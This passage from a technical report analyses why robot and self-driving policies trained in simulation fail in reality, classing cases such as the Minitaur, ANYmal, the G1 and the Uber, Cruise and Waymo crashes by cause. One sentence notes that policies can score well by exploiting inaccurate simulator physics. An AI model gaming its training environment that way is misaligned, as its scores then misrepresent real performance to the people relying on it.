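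### When a stand-in works

The successes and failures so far suggest that random disturbances and memory can stand in for a missing feature under three conditions:

1. The missing effect resembles a disturbance that the agent met in training.
2. The effect shows in the agent's history before the agent has to take a costly action.
3. The effect calls for a response that the agent has learned.

The rubber glove meets these conditions fairly well. It changes the grip and shape of the fingers, and training varied both friction and the dimensions of the hand. The cube's movements reveal the change as the hand works, and the policy can already adjust its grasp and try again. The weakness is that the hand can drop the cube before the policy has gathered much information about the glove. Akkaya and colleagues had the impression that drops were more common early in a trial.

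Gao and colleagues note in *Physical AI* that an image may leave an object's mass and friction uncertain, while a small push can reveal how it responds to force. A robot can use this method only if the push is safe.

The A1 can manage a wet patch because it can slip, notice the change and recover. The wheeled robot in the corridor doesn't have time to do that. Suppose the last 5 m before its line are wet. Even if it detects the water as soon as its wheels touch it and brakes at once, it will cross the line at 3.9 m/s. If it first needs half a second on the water, the length of history that Kumar and colleagues' method uses, it will cross at 4.5 m/s. A better memory can't solve this, because the wheels detect the water too late. The camera could detect it earlier, but training gave the robot no reason to respond to the shine. Only the cautious policy, which always brakes gently, avoids the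 timing problem.

Random forces on a simulated car can prepare it for gusts of wind or potholes, but they can't train it to pull over for an ambulance, even if it is able to pull over and the ambulance is visible and audible in good time. Nothing in the training resembles the duty to give way. Memory doesn't help either, because failing to yield causes no jolt or slip for the car to detect.

### A test with deliberate omissions

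It is hard to say exactly what the simulators for the hand and the A1 left out, and which omissions mattered. Deng and colleagues ran a more controlled test by leaving out features on purpose. Their simulator, which reduces the two-legged NAO robot to a moving point, lacks joints, balance, slipping feet and motor delays. They used it to compare several existing methods with their own, called ASTRA, which works as follows:

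1. The team records the real robot's states, actions and rewards.
2. For each recorded step, the function φ converts the real state into a simulator state. The simulator starts from there with the same action and predicts the next state, which the program stores alongside the real result.
3. A neural network with memory reads the history of simulator states and actions and compresses it into a summary, z. It learns to use z to correct the simulator's prediction, to predict the real reward, and to predict the next value of z.
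4. A policy trains in the corrected simulator and receives z as its input.
5. Another network learns to produce matching values of z from the real robot's data, so that the policy can run on the robot.

The training in step 3 minimizes a weighted sum of three errors,

L = λ₁L_trans + λ₂L_rew + λ₃L_abs.

L_abs is the squared distance between the corrected prediction and the simulator's version of the real next state. L_rew is the squared error in the predicted reward, and L_trans is large when the network assigned a low probability to the next z.

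The history includes any recent sharp turn, so the correction can differ between a steady NAO and an unsteady one, which no fixed parameter value could do. ASTRA is therefore a learned correction that partly restores the missing information, rather than domain randomization or system identification.

In the navigation task, the real NAO had to walk through a maze to a target zone without hitting a wall. In the other task, it had 30 seconds to kick a ball into a goal. "Direct transfer" means training in the uncorrected simulator. Simple randomization added noise to the actions and scaled them by up to 10%. COMPASS, a stronger randomization method, also varied friction and several other quantities. Neural-augmented simulation (NAS) corrects the simulator with a memory, as ASTRA does, but learns only to predict the next simulator state.

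| Method | Maze success | Ball-kicking success |
|---|---|---|
| Direct transfer | 27% ± 21 | 7% ± 3 |
| Simple randomization | 33% ± 31 | 12% ± 4 |
| Rapid motor adaptation | 51% ± 17 | 10% ± 1 |
| COMPASS | 50% ± 8 | 40% ± 25 |
| NAS | 53% ± 6 | 37% ± 22 |
| ASTRA | 73% ± 5 | 56% ± 5 |

Each figure is the average over three training runs, followed by the standard deviation between runs.

ASTRA had an advantage over the randomization methods because it learned from real recordings. It used 200 for ball-kicking and 50 for the maze, which the team rotated and shifted to make 200. But the recordings alone don't explain its success. A policy trained directly on real data, without a simulator, succeeded in only 17% of maze trials and 5% of ball-kicking trials. The direct-transfer policy, fine-tuned on real data, succeeded in 31% and 8%, respectively.

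Greater caution doesn't fully explain the result either. Deng and colleagues point out that most of the less successful policies took shorter routes through the maze and probably cut corners. But the COMPASS policy walked slightly further than ASTRA's in its successful trials (12.7 m against 12.3 m) and still succeeded much less often.

### Why COMPASS did better with the ball

COMPASS beat simple randomization by 17 percentage points in the maze and by 28 in ball-kicking. For ball-kicking, it varied the ball's position and speed, and its direction after contact. The simulator's simplified ball physics could not reproduce how a real foot deflects a ball. Random changes in direction were a reasonable substitute because they let the policy practise with kicks that went slightly wrong, so it could learn, for instance, to kick from places where a small error in direction matters less. That counts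 in favour of randomization, but somebody first had to realize that contact was a problem and add a random deflection to the simulator.

Rapid motor adaptation did about as well as COMPASS in the maze but hardly better than direct transfer in the ball task. This may be because a walking robot's drift shows in its recent movements in time for it to correct its course, whereas its history before a kick contains little about how the ball will leave its foot. Deng and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the comparison cannot isolate the cause because COMPASS varied several things at once. COMPASS's ball-kicking results also differed so much between the three runs that both its lead over simple randomization and its deficit against ASTRA are uncertain, although ASTRA's lead in the maze is more certain.

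### How much the simulator leaves out

Deng and colleagues also varied how much detail was missing, using a simulated humanoid in place of the real robot. They trained policies in three simpler simulators, with ten runs for each method.

- **Walker2D** treats the upper body as one rigid piece. The policy receives the positions of the legs, the joint angles and the foot contacts, but nothing about the arms, torso or centre of mass.
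- **Kinematics** includes the whole body and the position and velocity of every joint, but leaves out forces.
- **Extended Kinematics** adds the centre of mass and the velocity of the body as a whole.

After training in Walker2D, the policies from direct transfer, simple randomization and COMPASS all failed within 63 time steps on the full humanoid. All of them had memory, so memory alone was not enough. NAS lasted longer, and ASTRA kept its balance longest. With the Kinematics simulator, every method became more stable, and COMPASS overtook NAS. With Extended Kinematics, COMPASS and NAS both came close to a policy trained directly on the full humanoid, and ASTRA remained ahead. Randomization thus did well only when the simulator contained most of the information needed for balance.

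Another simulated test, in which a four-legged robot had to get through a long maze, compared ASTRA with versions that lacked some of its parts. The full method succeeded in 40% of trials. The success rate was 35% without the prediction of the next z, 29% without the prediction of rewards, and 27% without either, which leaves a method equivalent to NAS. Predicting rewards probably helps because it makes the network retain information that matters for the task, even if that information contributes little to predicting the next position.

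The study has several limits. The tests on the real robot used only three training runs per method, and the simple randomization baseline was weak because it varied only the actions. ASTRA also requires engineers to know φ, so they must already be able to calculate the simulator's variables from the robot's measurements. Deng and colleagues add that history may not be enough if the simulator leaves out too much. In the corridor, for example, a history of speeds and brake commands would not reveal a new puddle to ASTRA. If the water were always in the same place, the robot's position would reveal it, and a correction learned from real slides could make the robot brake earlier there.

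### When leaving out detail helps

Leaving some details out of a simulator can improve transfer. According to Deng and colleagues, Truong and co-authors found in 2023 that robots navigating by camera did better in the real world after training in a less detailed simulator, which moved the robot without calculating forces. The benefit was greatest when training time was limited.

Simpler simulators usually run faster, so a policy gets more practice in the same time. They may also contain fewer errors for a policy to exploit. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy can score very well in simulation by exploiting inaccurate physics, and a detailed but wrong contact model gives it more opportunities to do so. For a related reason, OpenAI's team withheld the readings of the hand's built-in touch sensors from the policy. The fingertip sensors measure fluid pressure, which depends on temperature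 and air pressure as well as force, so the team expected the readings to be hard to simulate.

A feature can be left out of the state without harm if it changes neither the best action nor the value of taking that action, which is Walsh and colleagues' condition for merging states. Navigation often comes close to meeting this condition. The robot's walking controller keeps it upright, so the navigation policy doesn't need information about joints and forces. If the robot drifts a few centimetres off course, the policy observes the new position and can steer back.

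The NAO's point-mass simulator makes a similar simplification, but direct transfer from it succeeded in only 27% of maze trials. Near a wall, a small drift can end the trial before the robot can correct it, whereas in an open hall it would only make the walk a little longer.

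## Robot failures sorted by cause

Much of the best evidence on failed transfer comes from walking robots, partly because falls are easy to notice and partly because several laboratories have tried different repairs on similar machines. We sort each failure by asking whether any parameter setting the simulator allowed would have prevented it. The answer is often less certain than it first appears from the published explanations.

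### Delay and motor torque in the Minitaur

In *Sim-to-Real* (2018), Tan, Zhang and colleagues trained the Minitaur, a four-legged robot with eight motors, to run. They took a Minitaur apart to measure and weigh its links, and measured the friction in its motors. The real robot still fell immediately when it ran a policy from their baseline simulator.

That simulator, Bullet, carried out every command and reported the result instantly. On the real robot, 15 to 19 milliseconds typically passed between a command from the policy's computer and the report of the resulting movement. A delay of 17 milliseconds hardly matters for slow corrections, but a correction that oscillates at 29 cycles per second arrives half a cycle late and pushes the wrong way. Training without the delay does not teach a policy to avoid such corrections.

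The simulated motors were unrealistic too. Tan and colleagues first replaced them with the textbook equation for an electric motor, in which torque is proportional to current. The simulated robot then walked well, but the real one often sank down or could not lift its feet, because real torque levels off at high currents. The team then replaced the proportional relation with a piecewise linear one that also levels off.

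They then tested whether random disturbances could replace the simulator improvements. They trained 100 trotting policies in each of three settings: the baseline simulator, the baseline simulator with random pushes of 130 to 220 newtons every 1.2 seconds, and the improved simulator with the same pushes. The three policies with the best simulated scores in each group got three runs each on the robot. Policies from the baseline simulator did badly on the robot whether or not they had trained with pushes, while those from the improved simulator did about as well as in simulation. Policies also failed on the robot if the simulator lacked either of the two improvements.

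Practice at recovering from random pushes doesn't prepare a policy for delays, likely because a random push is unrelated to the robot's own recent commands, whereas a delay makes the robot react to a situation that those commands have already changed.

This is one of the clearest results in favour of the claim, although the baseline simulator was tested only with random pushes, not with random masses or motor strengths. Tan and colleagues found that the two kinds of randomization had similar effects, so random masses would probably have failed too. Randomization helped once the simulator had a delay to vary. The team drew the delay from 0 to 40 milliseconds and also varied the mass, battery voltage and several other quantities. Using only four sensor readings as input, the resulting policies made the robot trot more than three metres without falling in all nine runs.

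The delay was a missing feature. Bullet had no setting for it, and the team had to keep a history of recent observations to add one, which enlarged the simulated state. Two robots in the same reported posture may have moved differently during the last 17 milliseconds and may need different commands.

The torque curve is harder to sort because its fault was neither a wrong parameter nor a missing feature. The simulator modeled torque as a straight-line function of current, and changing the torque constant could not make that line curve. The repair added no variable, because the simulator already had the current and only calculated the wrong torque from it. O'Hagan's simple machine had the same fault, since its losses depended only on the effort, which was already in the model. This kind of fault can reasonably be called a wrong equation. Randomizing or fitting parameters cannot supply a better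 equation or a missing feature, but a wrong equation is easier to repair because the simulator already has the information that the right equation needs.

### ANYmal's motors in 2019 and 2025

ANYmal is a four-legged robot with a spring between each motor and the joint it drives. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, point out that such motors have internal states nobody can measure directly, such as the speed of the motor behind the spring. Two joints with the same position and speed can therefore produce different torques, so in principle a state with only those two values is missing a feature.

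The team trained walking policies with three models of the motors:

- an ideal motor that produces any torque instantly,
- an analytical model that ran the motor's real control software, with measured parameters and with delay, damping and friction tuned by hand,
- a neural network trained on recordings from the real robot.

With the ideal or the analytical model, the real robot's legs shook violently and it could not take a single step without falling. The team had tuned the analytical model for more than a week. The training procedure was the same for all three models, and presumably included the 30 versions of the robot with link masses up to 15% off. If so, varying the masses did not prevent these failures.

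The network, which the team called an actuator net, predicts a joint's torque from the joint's speed and position error (the difference between its actual and commanded positions) at the present moment and 0.01 and 0.02 seconds earlier. The team included the earlier values to reveal the hidden states. They collected the training data in under four minutes, from joints with built-in torque sensors. On held-out recordings, the network's average error was 0.74 newton-metres, compared with 3.55 for the ideal motor model. On movements produced by the trained policies, the errors were 0.97 and 5.74.

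Using policies trained with the network, ANYmal walked for five minutes under random commands without a failure, beat its previous speed record by 25%, and got up from all nine awkward positions the team put it in.

Later work on the same line of robots makes it doubtful that a missing feature caused the failure, even though tuning had failed and adding information about the past had worked. *Towards bridging the gap* tested the 49-parameter fitting procedure on a newer ANYmal, which also has springs in its joints. The team trained three policies with identical rewards and without randomizing the robot's dynamics. One used only the manufacturer's description of the robot's shape and masses, another used the manufacturer's current actuator network, and the third used the fitted parameters.

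With the plain description, the robot lost control within about three seconds of walking forward, and a crane caught it. With the network or the fitted numbers, it walked steadily at about 0.85 m/s when told to walk at 1 m/s. When the robot hung in the air and moved its legs, the fitted simulator matched the real joints more closely than the network, which was off by about 5 degrees in one joint. The fit needed about 20 seconds of joint-angle recordings and no torque sensors.

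None of the 49 numbers describes a spring, and the paper leaves springs to future work. So the 2019 models may not have needed the spring's position. The analytical model had nearly a hundred parameters, many of them impossible to measure accurately, and a week of tuning by hand is a much weaker search than thousands of parallel simulations. Hwangbo and colleagues suspected that the shaking came from delays they had not modelled. They also report that their policies kept working with a drive whose spring was three times stiffer, which suggests that the spring's exact behaviour mattered little.

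The newer study does not settle the older case, because the robot, its software and the training all differ, and nobody reran the 2019 models with the newer fitting method. The ideal motor certainly lacked a delay, but it is unknown whether the analytical model lacked a feature or only had badly chosen parameters.

The 2025 fall is easier to sort, since better parameter values fixed it. Of the 49 values, 48 are ordinary joint settings and the other is a delay of 7.5 milliseconds. The delay was a missing feature under the strict test if the plain simulator had no setting for it. The paper doesn't report how the robot would have walked with only the other 48 values.

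The fitted values need not be physically accurate. In one hip joint of Tytan, another four-legged robot in the study, the fitted inertia was about four times the value the team expected from the motor and its software. The team attributes most of the excess to an underestimate of the thigh's inertia. O'Hagan would call the fitted inertia a tuning parameter, because it compensates for errors elsewhere in the model. It served its purpose, since the robot walked. The team warns that such values hold only while the robot keeps the same motor software, and that heat and wear shift them.

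The same study had a smaller failure that the fit did not remove. ANYmal was trained to run and reached about 4 m/s in simulation but only about 3 m/s in reality, because the real battery could not deliver more than 32 amperes and the simulator had no such limit. Lowering the maximum torque of every joint would have been a poor substitute for a current limit, because it would weaken a leg under heavy load even when the other three needed little current. The current drawn depends mainly on torques and speeds that the simulator already calculates, so the cause looks like a wrong equation. If the limit also changes with the battery's charge or temperature, the simulator lacks a state feature as well.

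### A heavy load on the Go2

In *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning*, Sobanbabu, He and colleagues (2025) strapped 4.7 kg to a Go2, about a third of the robot's weight. They had it jump forward, jump while turning, and follow commanded speeds and body angles. The robot received no information about its position in the room, so it could not correct its course, and errors in the simulator directly affected where it landed.

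A robot carrying an unrecorded load is one of the clearest real-world cases of a wrong parameter, since every physics simulator has a setting for mass. The difficulty is finding the right values. The team fitted ten numbers for the mass, centre of mass and rotational inertia of the robot's body, plus one number for each type of motor load.

The team collected recordings in two stages. They first recorded the robot under ordinary walking policies and roughly fitted the simulator's parameters. Then they used the fitted simulator to search for a sequence of walking commands that would be most informative about those parameters, ran those commands on the real robot and fitted again. They measured informativeness with Fisher information. Its inverse sets a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimate, so more information allows a more precise fit.

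Policies trained with the final values beat the baselines by 42% to 63% across tasks on the Go2 and on the G1, a humanoid robot. That is a good result for system identification, but the team had also changed an equation. An ordinary simulator delivers whatever torque the policy requests, up to a fixed limit. Theirs delivered

τ = κ tanh(τ_requested / κ),

where tanh is a curve that rises almost in a straight line at first and then flattens out. The number κ sets the level at which it flattens. If κ is 40 newton-metres, a request for 20 produces 18.5, a request for 40 produces 30.5, and a request for 80 produces only 38.6. This is much the same repair that Tan and colleagues made to the Minitaur's motors. The overall gain does not separate the effect of the curve from that of the fitted masses, so the failure was mixed, probably with wrong parameters as the larger part.

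### Humanoid jumps and kicks

Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, taught the G1 to imitate athletes from video, including a jump with a half-turn in the air. Policies that worked in simulation moved less accurately on the real robot. The team's remedy was a learned correction to the simulator's commands:

next state = f_sim(s, a + Δ(s, a)).

Here f_sim is the uncorrected simulator, s is the robot's current state and a is the policy's command. The program learned Δ by replaying recorded commands and adjusting them until the simulated robot's motion matched the recorded motion. It then trained the policy further in the corrected simulator, and the robot ran the new policy without the correction.

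The paper says that its method beats system identification and randomization. The detailed comparison took place between simulators, however, with policies from one simulator tested in another that stood in for the real world. When the team replayed movements recorded in a simulator called IsaacSim, the average error in body position, in millimetres, was:

| Length of replay | No correction | System identification | Learned correction |
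|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 s | 19.5 | 19.4 | 19.9 |
| 0.5 s | 33.3 | 32.1 | 26.8 |
| 1 s | 80.8 | 77.6 | 37.9 |

In *ASAP*, fitting parameters removed 4% of the error over one second, while the learned correction removed 53%. The poor result from fitting may reflect a poor choice of parameters, so it is not strong evidence that the remaining error was something no parameter could express. *ASAP* fitted the mass and centre of mass of the robot's body and the strength with which each joint follows its command, and it tried only a limited set of values. It left out joint friction, damping, motor inertia and delay, which *Towards bridging the gap* fitted to make ANYmal walk. *Towards bridging the gap* kept the joint-following strengths fixed because multiplying them, the inertia and the damping by the same factor leaves the motion unchanged.

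The comparison with randomization has a similar weakness. Gao and colleagues trained policies further with random noise on every command, which helped somewhat. The position error fell to 150 mm at best according to the text, or 173 mm according to a caption, against 126 mm with the learned correction. But the printed formula never gives negative noise, so on average the noise pushes every joint in the same direction. Noise centred on zero would have been a fairer test. The team's explanation is still plausible. The learned corrections were largest at the ankles and knees and differed between left and right, and noise of equal strength on every joint does not reproduce that pattern.

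On the real robot, the team compared the corrected policy only with the uncorrected one. The correction reduced the error from 61.2 to 50.2 mm for a kick and from 159 to 112 mm for a basketball player's celebration not used to train the correction. Correcting all 23 joints would have needed more than 400 recordings, so the team made 100 and corrected only the four ankle joints. They chose the ankles partly because rods connect the motors to the joint there, a linkage that ordinary models represent poorly.

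The correction receives only the present state and command, which the simulator already has, so it could not have made up for a missing hidden variable unless that variable was correlated with the visible ones. The error in simulating the linkage could well be a wrong equation, because the linkage's leverage presumably changes with the angle of the ankle. Gao and colleagues illustrate their method with a robot whose real motors are weaker than the simulated ones, which would be a wrong parameter. Their results do not distinguish a wrong equation from a wrong parameter.

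Motor temperature is a clearer example of a missing feature. While the team was collecting data, the athletic movements quickly overheated the motors, and two G1 robots broke. The recorded states include positions, speeds and orientations but no temperatures, so the learned correction could not have signaled the overheating to the policy. The loaded Go2 of Ségas and colleagues stopped after 19 minutes because of the same omission, although it was walking and overheated much more slowly.

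### Blocks that land in the wrong place

The failure in *CLASH* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) concerns the outcome of a collision. A robot arm holds one block and uses it to strike another, which slides and turns on a table. The simulator, MuJoCo, stays fast by approximating contact, for example by letting solid objects overlap slightly.

He, Guo and their co-authors searched for the contact parameters that best matched real collisions. With those parameters, MuJoCo predicted the result to within 10% for 64% of collisions with a half-cylinder, 50% with a square block and 49% with a triangular one. Their method trains a neural network to imitate 100,000 MuJoCo collisions, fits the contact parameters to ten real collisions, and then makes ten small adjustments to the network. It predicted 76%, 55% and 54% of the collisions correctly. A network trained on the ten real collisions alone predicted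 only 36% to 42% correctly, so most of what the better network learned still came from the imperfect simulator.

The difference was larger in the pushing test than in the prediction test. Policies trained in plain MuJoCo pushed the half-cylinder along a marked route in 7 of 30 attempts over three routes, compared with 18 of 30 for policies trained with the new collision model. He and colleagues do not state whether MuJoCo had its best-fitting parameters in the pushing test, so the prediction test is the more reliable comparison.

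Like MuJoCo, the adjusted network takes in the motion before the collision and the contact parameters. It has no new variables and no memory, so the gain suggests that MuJoCo's equation is wrong. Part of the gain may also come from a better parameter search, because the network makes the search more efficient and none of the baselines isolates the effect of the final adjustment.

Rotation remained a problem. When the robot had to knock a block into a chosen position with a single strike, the new model reduced the average position error for every shape, from 22–25 mm to 16–19 mm. The error in the final angle fell from 45 to 24 degrees for the half-cylinder, but it stayed above 70 degrees for the square block and rose from 38 to 42 degrees for the triangle. MuJoCo reproduced how the square block's sliding slowed down but not how its spinning did, and He and colleagues suspect the cause is how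 MuJoCo treats friction against twisting. MuJoCo has a separate setting for that friction, which they don't list among the fitted parameters, so some of the remaining error could come from an ordinary wrong parameter.

### How roboticists classify the causes

Aljalbout and colleagues sort the causes of the reality gap into four groups: dynamics, perception and sensing, actuation and control, and system design. The groups mostly follow the parts of a robot system, which helps engineers locate the cause of a failure. Each group includes both wrong parameters and missing features.

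Aljalbout and colleagues come closest to separating missing state features from wrong parameter values in their dynamics group, which has separate headings for modelling decisions, parameter values and "unmodeled effects" such as wear and heat. They also write that system identification may be ineffective when a simulator makes fundamentally inaccurate assumptions, for example when it treats a soft body as rigid, and they recommend a learned correction for such cases. This is close to the claim that system identification does not repair missing state features, although their example combines a wrong equation with a missing feature, the body's present deformation.

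Delay appears under several of their headings, including motors, power electronics and communication. In each case, the conclusion again depends on whether the simulator has a setting for delay.

Leaving the battery out of a simulator is a modelling decision. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, simulators rarely include a battery because its voltage depends on the present load, the temperature, the battery's age and its recent use. By that description, the voltage is a state feature. Tan and colleagues treated it as a parameter and drew a value between 14.0 and 16.8 volts, which was good enough for runs of about six seconds. When ANYmal ran at full speed, leaving out the battery's limits made the real robot a quarter slower than the simulated one.

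Physics that a simulator omits is not always a missing state feature. Sand gives way under a foot, for example, and a simulator with rigid ground has no variable for that. But Kumar and colleagues' A1 robot crossed sand without a failure after training on rigid ground, so that robot did not need to act differently on sand for that task. A faster or heavier robot might need that variable.

Aljalbout and colleagues describe a neural network that adds the forces and torques missing from an aerodynamic model of fast drone flight. If those forces depend only on the drone's present motion, the original model had a wrong equation. If they also depend on air the drone stirred up a moment earlier, the model lacked a state feature, and the network would need some memory to supply it.

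Simulated depth cameras, which measure the distance to each point in view, usually return the true distance plus simple random noise. Real depth cameras make errors that depend on the surface, and they lose readings at the edges of objects. A drinking glass is an extreme case because much of the camera's light passes through it, so the robot may receive the distance to the wall behind. Adding more random noise to the simulator would not prepare a robot for this, because noise scatters readings around the true distance and averages out over repeated looks, while the glass causes the same error every time. The simulator needs to represent how each material affects the camera.

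Some causes fit neither side well. A simulator advances time in small steps, and if the steps are too large, errors build up over a long task. The step length is a number that an engineer can change, so it counts as a wrong parameter under the sorting test, but nothing in the real world corresponds to it. The rewards that Aljalbout and colleagues discuss are mainly ones that rely on information a real robot lacks, such as exact collision data. A penalty that nobody thought to write, like the one for breaking a vase, has no heading of its own.

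They also list typical symptoms for most causes, but these overlap so much that a symptom alone rarely identifies the cause. For example, the violent shaking of ANYmal's legs in 2019 would fit their descriptions of unrealistic motor models, hidden filters in the motor software, worn parts and mismatched control frequencies.

### The verdicts

The table below sorts the failures by cause. The second-to-last row gives the number of broken G1 robots, and the last row is the overheating Go2 from Ségas and colleagues.

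| Failure | Effect of tuning or randomization | Repair | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minitaur falls because of delay | Random pushes did not help | Measured delay added to the simulator | Missing feature |
| Minitaur cannot lift its feet | No torque constant could fit | Torque curve that levels off | Wrong equation |
| ANYmal falls at its first step, 2019 | A week of hand-tuning failed | Network that uses recent joint motion | Undetermined |
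| ANYmal falls while walking forward, 2025 | 49 fitted numbers fixed it | The same | Wrong parameter, except perhaps the delay |
| ANYmal runs at 3 m/s instead of 4 | The 49 numbers did not remove it | None yet | Probably a wrong equation |
| Loaded Go2 moves inaccurately | Fitted values improved it greatly | The same, with a new torque curve | Mixed, mainly wrong parameters |
| G1 imitates athletes inaccurately | Little help between simulators, untested on the robot | Learned correction at the ankles | Undetermined |
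| Struck block lands in the wrong place | Errors remained after fitting | Collision model adjusted with ten real collisions | Probably a wrong equation |
| G1 motors overheat and two robots break | Not tested | None | Missing feature |
| Loaded Go2 overheats | Fitted dynamics and random payloads did not prevent it | Reward that accounts for future heating | Missing feature |

Better parameters accounted for most of the improvement in only two of the ten cases, and a missing feature was clearly to blame in only three. Those three all involve delay or heat, which engineers knew about and could add to a simulator once they saw the need.

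The proportions in the table are weak evidence about robot failures in general, because researchers usually publish a failure together with a method that repairs it, and the method tends to affect how the failure looks. *Towards bridging the gap* and Sobanbabu and colleagues offer better ways to fit parameters, and parameters were the main problem in their experiments. Fitted parameters fell short in the experiments of Gao and colleagues and He and colleagues, who offer learned corrections.

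The two studies of the G1 appeared within a few months of each other and share four authors, but their results with system identification differ. In *ASAP*, it is a baseline that hardly helps, while in the paper by Sobanbabu and colleagues, a more careful version performs best on the same model of robot. The tasks also differ, since the robot in *ASAP* leaps and kicks while the other follows commanded speeds, but the effort put into the fitting probably matters as well.

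The failures that are easiest and hardest to diagnose go unreported. An engineer who corrects a wrong mass in an afternoon does not write a paper about it, and a team that never finds out why its robot falls has little to publish. Published reports therefore undercount failures caused by wrong parameters, and probably also those caused by missing features.

The published cases are also nearly all about motion. None of the ten failures happened because a robot could not tell two kinds of object apart, which was the problem in the ambulance example. Researchers seldom run into that problem in the laboratory, because they decide which objects are in the room.

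## Driving failures sorted by cause

A self-driving car should meet unfamiliar objects far more often than a laboratory robot does, because nobody chooses what is on a public road. However, there is less evidence about what causes its failures. Accident reports and recall notices describe how a car behaved and which software the company changed, but they seldom mention a simulator. If a robotaxi drives into a chain, it is hard for outsiders to tell whether no simulated street had one, the sensors misread the real one, or a programmer wrote a poor rule for chains.

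In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect describes it on a recall form to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. The form has a field for the cause of the defect. For a robotaxi company, a recall is usually a software update to its own cars. In seven recall filings by the robotaxi companies Cruise and Waymo between 2023 and 2026, the cause field is either blank or marked "not reported". Only one of the seven mentions simulation, and it refers to tests that Cruise ran after a crash.

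The records can still show what a car's software lacked. In some failures, the software had no category for what the car encountered. In others, it had the category but misjudged the situation, or judged it correctly but responded badly because a threshold or priority was wrong. A missing category is only weak evidence that the feature was also missing from training, because engineers can write some of a car's rules by hand and train other parts on recordings of real traffic.

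### A pedestrian away from a crosswalk

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. The car was travelling at about 44 mph (20 m/s) when it first detected her, 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and as a cyclist, but never correctly predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent and relied on the human operator to take over. The operator had been looking down for about five seconds while her phone streamed a television show, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

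Fortune (2019) quoted the investigators' finding that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The details are more complicated than the missing category this suggests.

Uber's software sorted objects into vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and "other". It predicted each object's path from its recorded positions and a typical goal for its class. For example, it normally assigned a vehicle in a lane the goal of following that lane. It assigned no goal to unknown objects and treated them as stationary. It also assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could still predict from their speed and direction that they would cross, as long as it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

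The woman was not covered by that provision because the software kept putting her in other classes. Each time the class changed, the software also stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. This is state aliasing inside the car's software, which treated an object that had been moving sideways for several seconds the same as one that had just appeared in that spot.

Uber had also limited how the car could brake. When the software detected an emergency, it delayed any braking for one second to guard against false alarms. It could then gradually increase braking to at most 7 m/s², but only if this would avoid the collision altogether. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gently.

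By a rough calculation, these limits were not the main problem. Even with the one-second wait, the car needed about 61 m to stop, and it first detected the woman when she was more than 100 m away. A correct prediction within the first second or two would have let it stop in time. With only 1.2 seconds left, removing the wait would have reduced the impact speed by only about 4 m/s. Immediate full braking might have stopped the car roughly where the woman was, but Uber's limits did not allow braking that hard.

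After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when braking can only make a collision less severe. Uber also left the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking switched on and put a second operator back in the car.

This is the best official evidence that a distinction was missing from a driving system, but it does not show that a simulator lacked it too. Even if Uber had simulated thousands of people crossing away from crosswalks, software that discarded their histories would still have mispredicted many of them.

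### A person under the car

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard and steered right, but still hit the pedestrian. It stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging the pedestrian forward.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), Cruise wrote that its software decides whether to pull over or stay put based on the other road users involved, where the impact occurred and how severe it appears. In this case, the software wrongly registered a side impact. Cruise wrote that the same thing could happen after other collisions with a pedestrian low on the ground in front of the car. It recalled the software in all 950 vehicles and said the updated version would have kept the car still.

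The software clearly had categories for collisions and wrongly classified this one as a side impact. It is unknown whether the software could also represent a person beneath the car. If it couldn't, the classification error may have been only part of the problem, because a frontal collision that leaves a person under the bumper calls for a different response from one with a parked van.

Cruise then searched its driving records and ran "extensive simulation tests" of comparable circumstances. The review took about three weeks, partly because such circumstances are so rare. By the end of the review, if not earlier, Cruise's simulator could represent something like the crash. Cruise's filing doesn't show whether the simulator could already do so before October, which would mean the fault lay in the choice of test scenarios, or whether engineers had to add the scenario, which would mean the simulator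 had lacked a feature.

NHTSA also investigated how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians more generally, after two reported crashes and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. Those reports do not help classify the October crash by cause, but they make it harder to dismiss the crash as a one-off misreading.

### Poles, gates and a pickup towed at an angle

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has filed several recalls over collisions with objects. The easiest to sort by cause involves a crash on 21 May 2024, when an empty car pulling over in a Phoenix alley struck a wooden utility pole at low speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that had to occur together for such a collision. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface. The perception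 system had given the pole a low "damage score". The pole was in the car's intended path, and nothing else nearby would have made the car steer clear.

The low damage score was a wrong value for a quantity the software already had. The map could also represent hard road edges, but someone had failed to draw one. Waymo corrected both errors in all 672 cars within about two weeks. Neither repair needed a new kind of variable, so the failure looks like the driving-software equivalent of a wrong parameter. This doesn't explain why the score was low. One possibility is a gap in the training data, since a network trained mostly on poles beside kerbs might misjudge a pole in the middle of an alley.

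Collisions with gates and chains are harder to sort by cause. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers sixteen collisions between December 2022 and December 2024, seven that the regulator had asked about and nine more that Waymo reported. None injured anyone. Waymo attributed them to how its software detected the barrier or how it reacted, without specifying which. That explanation could apply to a chain the car failed to detect, one it misclassified as harmless, or one it identified correctly but did not avoid.

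Waymo had identified chains and gates as a weakness before NHTSA opened its inquiry in May 2024. It updated the software in stages and wrote that the version released in November 2024 "significantly reduced" the likelihood of such collisions. Gradual improvement over several releases is more typical of better detection than of adding a single missing switch, but this is only a guess.

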